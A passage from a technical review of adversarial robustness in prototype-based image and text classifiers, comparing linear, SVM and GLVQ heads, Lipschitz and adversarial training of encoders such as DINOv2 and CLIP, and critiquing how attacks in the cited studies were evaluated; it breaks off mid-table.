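All three model sizes fail under attack without dithering, but the large model appears to lose nothing when dithering is used. However, the last column only measures how well dithering removes SIA noise that was not designed to withstand it.

Belousov and colleagues ran an adaptive attack only on the small model. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so their attacker computed gradients as if the rounding step were absent. In the worst case over several settings, precision fell from 72.0% to 67.6%. On PascalVOC classification, with a blur after the dithering, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 77.3%.

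These small drops may reflect a poor attack more than a good defence. When the attacker applied the defence's three-level rounding at every step, PascalVOC accuracy was 89.9%, higher than against the attacker who ignored the defence. Knowing about the defence should not make an attack weaker, so the approximate gradients were probably misleading. As the paper describes it, the attack also did not simulate the blur, although computing gradients through a blur is easy.

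### Anomaly detection and the size of the encoder

Unlike the feature attacks, Khan and Krawczyk's attack on their DINOv2 anomaly detector uses the stored examples. To obtain gradients, they trained a three-layer network on 50 further flawless images to predict log(1 + d), where d is the distance from a patch embedding to its nearest stored patch. On held-out images, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was above 0.85. The attack raised the predicted distance in flawless regions and lowered it in defective ones, which requires knowing where the defects are.

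Storing more examples barely helped the undefended detector. On the MVTec-AD benchmark, its AUC under attack was 20.8% with one reference image per product and 23.5% with eight. With the defence, the same increase in references raised the AUC under attack from 65.1% to 82.6%, probably because the network that cleans up disturbed embeddings had more images to learn from. That network contributed most to detecting defective products. With four references, it reached 78.4% alone, while shifting the image reached 53.7% alone and the two together reached 76.2%. Adding the shifts did improve the location of defects within the image.

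Khan and Krawczyk also report that the defended detector kept an AUC of 93.6% under a Euclidean budget of 64/255. This budget is small, so the result does not show that the detector resists Euclidean attacks in general. Their images contain about 600,000 numbers, and a perturbation that changes each one by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 24, nearly 100 times the budget.

The main test was repeated with three sizes of DINOv2, four references and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how well the detector finds the defective regions.

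| DINOv2 model | Embedding dimension | AUC under attack, defended | Region overlap under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 76.2% | 64.4 |
| Base | 768 | 68.0% | 51.3 |
| Large | 1024 | 69.8% | 46.1 |

The smallest encoder did best on both measures. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that deeper encoders amplify small changes to the image more, which in the margin theory means a larger stretch. They did not measure the stretch, and at least two other explanations fit. The small model may be better for this kind of detector even without an attack, as earlier work had found, and the comparison includes no clean scores for the other two sizes to test this. The clean-up network may also have learned less well for the larger encoders, because it grows from about 0.3 million weights at 384 dimensions to 2.1 million at 1024, while the number of reference images stays at four.

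This result is compatible with the Geneva group's finding that all sizes of DINOv2 fail, because the Geneva group's near-zero scores are for undefended encoders, while Khan and Krawczyk compared sizes only with their defence on. With a defence, how model size affects robustness depends on the defence and the task. Larger models did better with Robustness Tokens and with dithering, but worse in anomaly detection. None of these experiments isolates the effect of embedding dimension, so they don't support choosing a shorter or longer embedding for robustness.

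Switching to a newer encoder may not solve the problem either. Siméoni and colleagues report that a linear layer on DINOv3 beats one on DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions, and by 13 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. DINOv3 also had the best results in their comparison on images with blur, noise and similar damage. These results don't show that DINOv3 resists attack, because DINOv2 also withstands blur and JPEG compression but still fails under attack. The feature attack needs only gradients through the encoder, so a team considering DINOv3 could test it this way before relying on it.

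### Attacks on the explanation

An attacker can also change the explanation a prototype classifier displays without changing its predicted label. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) demonstrates this on ProtoPNets that identify bird species. These networks had fine-tuned encoders, but the attack exploits the same weakness as the attacks on frozen ones: images that look alike to a person can have very different embeddings.

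For each bird, Hoffmann and colleagues picked a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to lower the prototype's similarity to that place and raise its similarity to a different one. In one example, the attacked network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, and still named the right species.

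The attack was tested on 200 correctly classified images by trying to move each of the five prototypes that best matched the image. It counted as a success on an image if at least one prototype moved. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training.

| Encoder and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Explanations moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
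| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training made the explanations harder to move but lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. The success rates use a lenient criterion, since an attack counts as successful if it can move just one prototype out of five.

In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on data in which the photographs of half the species had been heavily JPEG-compressed, as might happen if a team collected images from several sources. A network with a VGG-19 encoder was 81.1% accurate on test images with the same pattern of compression, but 49.6% accurate on the original test images. The network had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species, but users could not tell this from the explanations,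 which showed only bird parts. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, removed most of the gap. The VGG-19 network then scored 74.6% on compressed images and 76.3% on originals.

Later work has shown that stored prototypes can be misleading. Baniecki and Biecek gave a bird classifier prototypes from photographs of cars. Simply training the network with these prototypes lowered its accuracy by about 12.5 points on average. Their manipulation method recovered about 9 of those points, so the final network was nearly as accurate as the original even though its explanations showed pictures of cars. This attack requires control over training, so it mainly concerns users who obtain a finished model from someone else.

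Ordinary training can produce a milder form of the same problem. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) trained a small network to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits, and it reached 99.83% accuracy. One of its four prototypes looked like a clear zero, and the twelve test images nearest to it were all zeros. Yet the final layer assigned 66% of that prototype's weight to the class of other digits. This can happen because the layer learns how to weight the distances to all the prototypes without regard to what they look like. A nearest-prototype rule with fixed labels prevents this mismatch because each prototype can support only the class it came from.

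## Controlled experiments: different classifiers on the same embedding

One prototype classifier may withstand attack better than another because of its encoder, its head, or the loss used to train the head. One way to separate these causes is to freeze one encoder, fit several heads to its embeddings, and attack each complete classifier. Khan and colleagues did this in November 2026 and found that prototype heads were usually more robust than linear ones. However, the attacks may have been weaker against the prototype heads, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

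### Three heads and two encoders

Khan and colleagues compared a linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a GLVQ head with one prototype per class. They put each head on two encoders, a standard one and a "Lipschitz-trained" one whose training penalised stretch, giving six classifiers per dataset. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. All results are averages over five splits of the training data.

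The encoders were small convolutional networks with 16-dimensional embeddings for MNIST and 64-dimensional embeddings for the other two datasets. The team first trained the encoder and the linear layer together on the task for 50 epochs, then froze the encoder and fitted the SVM and the prototypes to its embeddings, leaving the linear layer unchanged. Unlike DINOv2 in most of the experiments above, these encoders were trained on the task before being frozen, and the results may not carry over to large pretrained encoders.

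The GLVQ loss rewards an embedding for being closer to the right prototype than to the wrong one. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, write it with squared distances. If D₊ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and D₋ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, the loss for one image is an increasing function of

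μ = (D₊ − D₋) / (D₊ + D₋).

μ runs from −1, when the embedding coincides with the right prototype, to 1, when it coincides with a wrong one, and it is negative whenever the label is correct. If the embedding is 8 from the right prototype and 10 from the wrong one, μ is (64 − 100)/164, or about −0.22. Doubling every distance leaves μ unchanged, so training cannot lower the loss just by enlarging the embedding.

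In this study the prototypes are images. Each starts as a random training image of its class, and training adjusts its pixels by backpropagating the GLVQ loss through the frozen encoder. Khan and colleagues chose image prototypes so that users can look at them. However, attackers make adversarial examples in the same way, by following gradients through an encoder to change an image's embedding. If the encoder is easy to attack, a trained prototype may still look like its starting image even though its embedding has moved far away.

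### The Lipschitz loss

For each training image x, the program makes a noisy copy y by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The Lipschitz loss for the pair is

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L² × ‖x − y‖²),

where L is the desired limit on the stretch. The loss is zero if the embedding moves no more than L times as far as the image did. The first stage of training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus λ times this penalty, with λ = 10 and L = 0.032 in the main experiments.

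On MNIST, σ is 0.1 and an image has 784 pixels, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The embedding may move by 0.032 × 2.8, or about 0.09, without penalty. If it moves by 0.3, the loss is 0.09 − 0.008 = 0.082. The method needs one extra pass through the encoder per batch, which takes much less computation than attacking every training image.

The limit of 0.032 acts mostly as a general penalty on movement. When Khan and colleagues set L to 0, so that the penalty applied to any movement, the training curves were almost the same. With L at about 0.7 or higher, the penalty nearly disappeared.

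### Clean accuracy

| Head | Encoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Standard | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| SVM | Standard | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| GLVQ | Standard | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Linear | Lipschitz-trained | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% |
| SVM | Lipschitz-trained | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| GLVQ | Lipschitz-trained | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |

The choice of head matters little here except on Imagenette, where the SVM beats the linear layer by five points on the standard encoder. Lipschitz training does not lower accuracy on MNIST, but lowers it by about two to three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette. Part of the Imagenette drop probably comes from slower learning, since all models trained for the same 50 epochs.

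Results are similar with large pretrained encoders. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) compares heads on frozen features from MetaCLIP-H, an encoder trained on images and captions. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, matched or beat the prototype-based head on all three datasets. Replacing the prototypes with random or shuffled ones changed the prototype-based head's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Using a prototype-based head therefore needs a justification other than clean accuracy, such as robustness or explanations.

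### Accuracy under attack

The results were clearest on MNIST. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, GLVQ on the Lipschitz-trained encoder had 52.9% accuracy, while all three heads on the standard encoder were near zero. Under the weaker FGSM attack, the same model had about 81% accuracy at a budget of 0.20 and 43% at 0.40.

The Carlini-Wagner attack separates the two effects better, because it measures how much an input must change before each model's label flips. The table gives the average Euclidean length of that change on MNIST.

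| Head | Standard encoder | Lipschitz-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or SVM | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| GLVQ | 1.57 | 2.93 |

Lipschitz training of the encoder multiplied the required change by about 2.0 for the linear heads and 1.9 for GLVQ. Switching from a linear head to GLVQ multiplied it by 1.7 on the standard encoder and 1.6 on the Lipschitz-trained one. So on MNIST, Lipschitz training and GLVQ contributed similar amounts, and each helped about as much whether or not the other was used.

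The pattern doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. GLVQ on the Lipschitz-trained encoder was the most robust model under PGD, but under the Carlini-Wagner attack the change needed to fool GLVQ was 0.194 with or without Lipschitz training. The paper is inconsistent about whether Lipschitz training helped the other two heads, describing a clear gain at small budgets in one passage and no improvement in another.

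On Imagenette, the SVM on the Lipschitz-trained encoder was the most accurate model under PGD at the budgets where accuracy was still substantial, and GLVQ on the same encoder was second. Under FGSM, GLVQ led from a budget of about 0.016 and kept 10.8% accuracy at the largest budget, 17/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed larger changes to fool either GLVQ model than to fool the linear and SVM heads, as it had on CIFAR-10. With Lipschitz training, the change needed to fool GLVQ rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation. This gain of 0.027 means little, because the value for the standard linear model, which does not use Lipschitz training, shifted from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs of the attack. At 0.46, the linear head would rank above both GLVQ models.

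Khan and colleagues started each PGD attack from only one random position and did not use AutoAttack, as they acknowledge, so all their accuracies under attack are upper limits. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness when a model uses randomness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-examines a head on frozen features from an image-generating model. Earlier work had reported 46.0% accuracy for it under AutoAttack, but an attack that averaged its gradients over the model's random noise lowered this to 17.3%.

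### How well the encoder respects the limit

The theorem that turns a margin into a radius in pixels requires a true upper bound on the stretch, which Lipschitz training does not guarantee. After training with λ = 10, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit of 0.032. Raising λ enforces the limit more strictly but can ruin the classifier.

| Dataset | λ | Pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
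|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

Even a violation rate of zero would leave a large gap, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the size of the gap. Suppose the encoder is roughly linear near an image, with n inputs and k outputs, and let S be the sum of its squared singular values. The root-mean-square stretch over random directions is √(S/n). At most k singular values are nonzero, so the largest is at least √(S/k). The encoder therefore stretches the worst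 direction at least √(n/k) times as much as a typical random one.

For MNIST, √(784/16) is 7, so an average stretch of 0.028 implies a worst-case stretch of at least about 0.2, six times the limit. For CIFAR-10, the factor is √(3072/64), or about 6.9, and the worst-case stretch is at least 0.56. For the same reason, the lack of effect from a limit of 0.7 shows only that random noise does not reveal a larger stretch, and ordinary training could still produce one.

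### Why prototypes might beat a linear layer

With one prototype per class, the GLVQ head is a linear classifier, so its robustness can't come from the shape of its boundaries. Khan and colleagues suggest that GLVQ does better because its decision rule has a margin and a softmax layer has none, but the distance to a linear layer's boundary is just as easy to compute. Two other explanations remain. The study tests neither, so the rest of this discussion is analysis, not a reported finding.

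The first is that training with the GLVQ loss gives better weights. Suppose two classes have their centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A vertical boundary halfway between them is 2 away from each centre. A boundary through the same point but tilted by 45 degrees also separates the centres, but is only 1.41 away from each. Cross-entropy training can stop at a tilted boundary once the model classifies the training images correctly with high confidence, whereas a boundary between two prototypes is always perpendicular to the line joining them. In the earlier pixel-based experiment on MNIST, GLVQ withstood PGD and prototypes fitted with cross-entropy did not, which also shows that the loss matters.

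The SVM is harder to fit into this explanation, since it is designed to place boundaries far from the data. One possible reason is that it was trained to separate each class from all the others together. This does not maximise the distance to the boundary between any particular pair of classes, which is the boundary an attacker has to cross.

The second explanation is that the attacks on GLVQ were worse. Khan and colleagues attacked the linear and SVM heads by raising the cross-entropy loss, and the GLVQ heads by raising the GLVQ loss. The gradient of μ with respect to the embedding z points in the direction

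D₋ × (z − w₊) − D₊ × (z − w₋),

where w₊ and w₋ are the right and wrong prototypes. Take w₊ = (0, 0), w₋ = (10, 0) and z = (0, 1). The squared distances are 1 and 101, so the direction is 101 × (0, 1) − 1 × (−10, 1) = (10, 100). The boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes, and the shortest way to it is horizontal, but the gradient points almost straight up. Moving straight up makes the two distances more equal and so raises the loss towards zero, without ever changing the label.

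An attacker who increased D₊ − D₋ instead would avoid this problem, because the gradient of that difference, 2(w₋ − w₊), points directly at the boundary from anywhere. In the example it is (20, 0). The gradient of cross-entropy on a linear layer also points roughly towards the boundary, because it is a weighted average of the directions towards the rival classes, with most weight on the strongest rivals.

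PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can partly correct a poor initial direction. By the time the embedding in the example reaches (0, 5), the direction is (250, 500), which is less steep. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. A loss whose gradient points in a poor direction would therefore make GLVQ look especially good under FGSM, and Khan and colleagues found larger gains under FGSM than under PGD. On Imagenette, GLVQ led under FGSM but not under PGD.

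However, the Carlini-Wagner results on MNIST suggest that some of the prototype head's advantage there is real, if the team used the attack in its usual form. That form works on the difference between class scores, which for a prototype head would be a difference of distances, so the attack should be well suited to it. Yet on the standard encoder, fooling GLVQ still took a change 1.7 times as large as fooling the linear heads.

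### Earlier cases of a misleading attack loss

A nearest-prototype head has looked robust for this kind of reason before. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest of several fixed points in the embedding. Its developers had attacked it by raising the cross-entropy loss, with the negative distances as scores. The highest score was close to 0 and the others were near −200, and such large gaps make cross-entropy hard to optimise. Dividing the scores by a constant, which leaves every label the same, lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. An attack that reduced the squared distance to each wrong point in turn lowered it to below 0.5%, with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

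Such failures were common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences at one conference relied on gradients that misled the attacker. Khan and colleagues report making a similar mistake in preliminary experiments with L = 1. They included the Lipschitz loss in the loss that the attack increased, which made the models look much more robust than they were.

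That admission also affects how to read the April 2026 version of the study, in which Khalid and Paaßen used L = 1, tested only FGSM attacks, and reported that GLVQ with Lipschitz training was consistently the most robust model. According to the later paper, a limit this loose leaves the penalty almost inactive, so it is unclear what could have produced the gain. The later paper doesn't specify whether the April results contain the mistake, but those results add little to the November evidence.

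A fair comparison would be easy to run. Khan and colleagues already copied the SVM's weights into a linear layer so that they could attack it in the same way as the original layer. They could also convert the GLVQ prototypes into an equivalent linear layer and attack all three heads using the same loss, ideally with rescaled scores, several restarts and a separate attempt for each wrong class.

### Euclidean heads on robust encoders

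Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, also credits the head with a large effect. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 with a linear head collapsed under a very small attack, while a ResNet-34 with a Euclidean prototype head stayed accurate. Wang trained both networks in the ordinary way, so their encoders may have differed too.

Wang's theoretical argument compares the fractional change in each head's score when the embedding moves slightly. In high dimensions, an embedding is nearly perpendicular to most weight vectors, so a linear layer's scores are close to zero and the fractional change is large. Distances are not close to zero, so their fractional change is smaller.

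But labels depend on the differences between scores, and fractional changes are a poor measure of those. Suppose a linear layer gives the right class a score of 0.1 and the next-highest class a score of −5. Changing the first score by 0.1 changes it by 100%, but the label stays the same. Adding 100 to both scores cuts the fractional change to about 0.1% without altering any label. The argument therefore cannot explain why a Euclidean head with one prototype per class would be more robust than a linear layer with the same boundaries.

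A more controlled test gave mixed results. Wang took published models already trained to resist attacks and replaced only the head. On CIFAR-100, a plain Euclidean head improved accuracy by 4.6% under an attack that raises cross-entropy, the loss that had produced misleading results in the earlier evaluation. On ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5% and accuracy under attack, with a budget of 4/255, from 58.3% to 55.1%.

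Wang's full method did better, gaining 0.4 to 5.6 points across eleven comparisons. It blends stored class averages with averages computed from the images being classified together, grouped by the linear layer's predictions. The gains come from this combination, not from Euclidean distance alone. Because the method makes gradients unreliable, Wang attacked it through two smoother substitute models and added an attack that needs no gradients.

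### The same prototype loss in a different space

Saralajew and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the loss and changing the space. They trained GLVQ on raw MNIST pixels and compared it with GMLVQ, a variant that first multiplies the image by a learned matrix, which is about the simplest encoder possible. The last column of the table gives the accuracy under the strongest of six attacks on each image, where an attack may change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.5.

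| Model | Prototypes per class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ on pixels | 1 | 83% | 49% |
| GLVQ on pixels | 128 | 95% | 68% |
| GMLVQ, learned matrix | 1 | 88% | 3% |
| GMLVQ, learned matrix | 49 | 93% | 3% |
| Convolutional network | None | 99% | 50% |

With one prototype per class, the learned matrix raised clean accuracy by five points and removed almost all the robustness. Both models maximise a margin, but GMLVQ does so after applying the matrix, where a wide margin can correspond to a tiny one in pixels. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the matrix collapses some directions and greatly stretches others, which an attacker can exploit. This is strong evidence that a prototype head cannot make up for a fragile embedding, though the encoder here was trained together with the prototypes rather than frozen.

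### Prototype heads on language models

In an older comparison, *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested prototype heads on text, using the language models BERT, BART and Electra as encoders. They froze all but the last layer of each encoder and trained that layer separately for each head, so the embeddings were similar but not identical. The prototype head measures the embedding's distance to each of 2 to 64 prototypes and passes these distances to a linear layer, rather than simply choosing the nearest prototype.

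The attacks replace words with synonyms or introduce misspellings. In the targeted tests, a program searched for changes that fooled the model being tested. In the static tests, every model received the same altered texts, which had already fooled three other language models. The table shows results for BERT under TextFooler, which swaps important words for synonyms. "Best" is the result with the most robust prototype settings, and "average" is the mean over all settings.

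| Dataset | Targeted attack success, ordinary head | Prototypes, best | Prototypes, average | Static accuracy, ordinary head | Prototypes, best | Prototypes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 88.8% | 70.5% | 82.1% | 80.7% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Wikipedia categories | 61.3% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 82.0% | 85.8% | 79.4% |
| Film reviews | 99.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% | 85.9% | 86.5% | 79.2% |

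Prototypes beat the ordinary head in 93.7% of the static comparisons with the best settings, but in only 31.2% averaged over all settings. The first figure overstates the prototypes' advantage, because Sourati and colleagues chose the best settings by the robustness scores themselves. Their options allow 270 combinations for each encoder, and the best of 270 results will often beat a single ordinary model by chance.

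The gain under targeted attacks remains after averaging, and misleading gradients cannot explain it, because these attacks use only the model's outputs. But the contrast with the static tests is suspicious, because prototypes that made the classifier less sensitive to synonyms and misspellings should also help with texts altered in advance. A head that only made harmful changes harder to find would produce the observed pattern, a gain when the attacker must search against it and little or none otherwise. The static test AdvGLUE, a public collection of altered film-review sentences, fits this explanation less well. On it, the average prototype model beat the ordinary one with all three encoders, for example by 47.1% to 42.0% with BERT.

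Sourati and colleagues attribute the robustness to the prototype design itself, but found that it depends heavily on two settings. Two prototypes were too few, while four to 64 gave similar robustness. A strong penalty that pulls training texts close to their nearest prototype made the models easier to attack. Using Euclidean or cosine distance made no clear difference. Training an ordinary model on altered texts worked better than adding prototypes in 71.2% of the static comparisons.

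## Training experiments: making the embedding itself robust

A prototype head cannot make up for a fragile embedding, so several groups have trained the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the clean original. Accuracy under attack often rises from almost zero to between 40% and 80%, depending on the task and the attack budget. Clean accuracy usually falls, and the protection weakens quickly against attacks larger than those used in training.

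### Training with labels and without

Adversarial training with labels looks for the encoder weights that minimise the sum, over all training images, of

max L(x + η, y), where η is no larger than ε.

At every step, the program runs a short PGD attack on the current model and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The model therefore trains on image changes close to the most damaging ones, whereas the Lipschitz training of Khan and colleagues uses random noise.

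TeCoA (2023) applies this idea to CLIP, with captions such as "a photo of a dog" as the prototypes. It keeps the captions for the ImageNet classes fixed and trains the image encoder to match attacked photographs to the right caption. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses. Training uses only these captions, so it can distort the embeddings of other classes. It also uses only cosine similarity, so embedding lengths can change arbitrarily, which would disturb a Euclidean head on unscaled embeddings.

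Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. Write f₀ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and f for the copy in training. The loss for an image x is

max ‖f(x + η) − f₀(x)‖², where η is no larger than ε.

Since η = 0 is one of the permitted changes, a low loss also means that the clean embedding stays close to the original. *Robustness Tokens* has a similar goal but leaves the encoder's weights unchanged.

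This loss works well with the margin certificate. Suppose the prototypes come from the original encoder and an image has a margin of 1 under that encoder. If its FARE loss is 0.64, no permitted attack can move the new encoder's embedding more than 0.8 from the original encoder's clean embedding, so the label stays the same. In practice this does not guarantee that the label stays the same, because PGD finds the maximum only approximately and the loss can be higher on new images than on training images.

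Schlarmann and colleagues prove a related bound for cosine similarity. If fine-tuning moves an image's embedding by r, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 2r/‖f₀(x)‖. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 1, the change is at most 0.2. The label could change if the similarities of the two best captions were less than 0.4 apart.

They also tested whether the new embeddings work in a system built for the old ones. LLaVA, a language model that can answer questions about images, uses CLIP as a frozen encoder. Replacing CLIP with a FARE encoder trained at a budget of 2/255 lowered LLaVA's average score on four tasks from 76.2 to 71.1, while a TeCoA encoder lowered it to 61.6. Prototypes stored before fine-tuning should therefore stay more useful with FARE than with TeCoA, although recomputing them is safer when the original images are available.

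### Robust encoders that decide by distance

Most tests of robust encoders use captions or a linear layer. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a nearest-prototype head. In its main test, a model is given a reference image and two candidates, and must pick the candidate that people judged more similar to the reference. It picks the one with the higher cosine similarity to the reference, so the candidates act as two prototypes. The attacker alters the reference image.

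They fine-tuned each encoder on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy on NIGHTS, a collection of synthetic images with human similarity judgements.

| Encoder | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Euclidean attack, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO, base, with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| CLIP, base | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP, base, with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
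| CLIP, base, with TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 79.7% |

The attack suits the decision rule because, with two candidates, raising cross-entropy is the same as raising the difference between the two similarities. It therefore avoids the poor gradient directions that may have made GLVQ look strong. However, guessing would score 50% and the attacker has only one wrong candidate to aim for, so a classifier with ten or a hundred classes would probably lose more accuracy. On BAPPS, a test with small distorted image patches, the robust DINO encoder scored only 23.7% under the ℓ∞ attack.

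Clean accuracy, measured as agreement with human judgements of similarity, rose for every encoder in the table, and Croce and colleagues report the same for DINOv2. Such a gain is unusual for adversarial training. Robust versions of CLIP lose accuracy when predicting class labels.

In another test, the program decided whether a photograph was unsafe by retrieving similar stored images. The attacks altered unsafe photographs so that the program would label them safe, using perturbations of up to 8/255. CLIP with FARE still classified 75% of the altered photographs correctly, while the competing encoders stayed below 40%. On unaltered photographs, the accuracy of CLIP with FARE was above 90%, close to that of ordinary CLIP.

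A robust encoder may also make prototypes easier to inspect. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed it until its embedding resembled that of a chosen photograph. The result was noise with ordinary CLIP but showed recognisable content with the robust version. The same procedure might produce a picture for a prototype that is a class average.

### Robust encoders from 2026

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that robust fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains the encoder to match each of a million attacked web images with its own caption rather than a class name. The full version also penalizes movement of the attacked embeddings and changes in the similarity scores.

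The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets not used to train the encoders. The captions serve as prototypes, and both the training and the attacks use a budget of 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

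FARE preserves the most clean accuracy, while TeCoA is more robust. The NIGHTS results under attack show the same pattern. AdvFLYP improves on TeCoA in both clean accuracy and robustness. TGA-ZSR, which trains the encoder to attend to the image regions that match the caption, performs almost as well under PGD but fails completely under AutoAttack.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Under AutoAttack, AdvFLYP scored 50.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 11.5% on satellite images and 5.7% on aircraft models. The penalty for moving embeddings mainly protected clean accuracy. Used alone, it raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at about 35%.

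For encoders of the DINO family, the strongest recent results use labels. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports adversarial training on ImageNet that starts from DINOv3 weights. The training adds four million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The paper's own contribution is an alignment loss,

−cos(g(f(x + η)), h(x)),

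which pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards features h(x) that a frozen diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. The small network g translates between the two spaces. The table gives results for a base-size vision transformer with an ordinary classification layer and an attack budget of 4/255.

| Starting weights | Alignment loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
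| Random | No | 70.69% | 48.06% |
| Random | Yes | 73.77% | 50.24% |
| DINOv3 | No | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| DINOv3 | Yes | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Pretraining therefore helps robustness when the encoder is trained further, but not when it is frozen. Without the alignment loss, starting from DINOv3 added almost 7 points under attack.

When the team replaced the diffusion features with features from DINOv3, CLIP or a masked autoencoder, training collapsed at every strength of the alignment loss they tried. They suggest that those encoders never learned features that stay stable under noise. FARE complicates this explanation, because it successfully trains encoders to match the clean embeddings of CLIP and DINO. One difference is that FARE has no classification loss that could conflict with the matching.

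The paper also nearly supplies the missing test of embedding dimension. The team projected the embeddings of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks onto their first K principal components before classifying them. Clean accuracy rose steadily with K, but robust accuracy peaked and then declined. For a network with plain adversarial training, 14 components recovered 99% of the clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was highest with 9. With synthetic images and the alignment loss, 15 components recovered 99% of the clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was highest with 23. Attacks seem to exploit low-variance directions that contribute little to accuracy, which supports trying PCA before a prototype head. However, the paper describes projecting the embeddings of attacked images, not attacking the classifier with the projection in place. An attacker who knew about the projection could concentrate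 on the directions that remain.

### Adv-DPNP: prototypes within adversarial training

*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-DPNP, a method that makes prototypes part of adversarial training. Each class has one vector that serves as both its final-layer weights and its prototype. Training rescales these vectors to length 40 at the start of every epoch, and because their lengths are equal, the final layer is also a nearest-prototype classifier. The encoder, a ResNet-18, learns the task together with the prototypes.

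The loss combines four terms:

- cross-entropy on clean and attacked images;
- the squared distance from each embedding to the prototype of its class;
- a term that pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival;
- a penalty on differences between the predicted probabilities for a clean image and its attacked copy.

Clean images update both the encoder and the prototypes. Attacked images update only the encoder, because attacks move embeddings towards the wrong classes, and prototypes updated on those embeddings would drift too.

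The table compares Adv-DPNP with other training methods for the same network at a budget of 8/255. TRADES penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked inputs, and AT-HE rescales embeddings and weights to unit length.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.00% | 76.24% | 0.00% |
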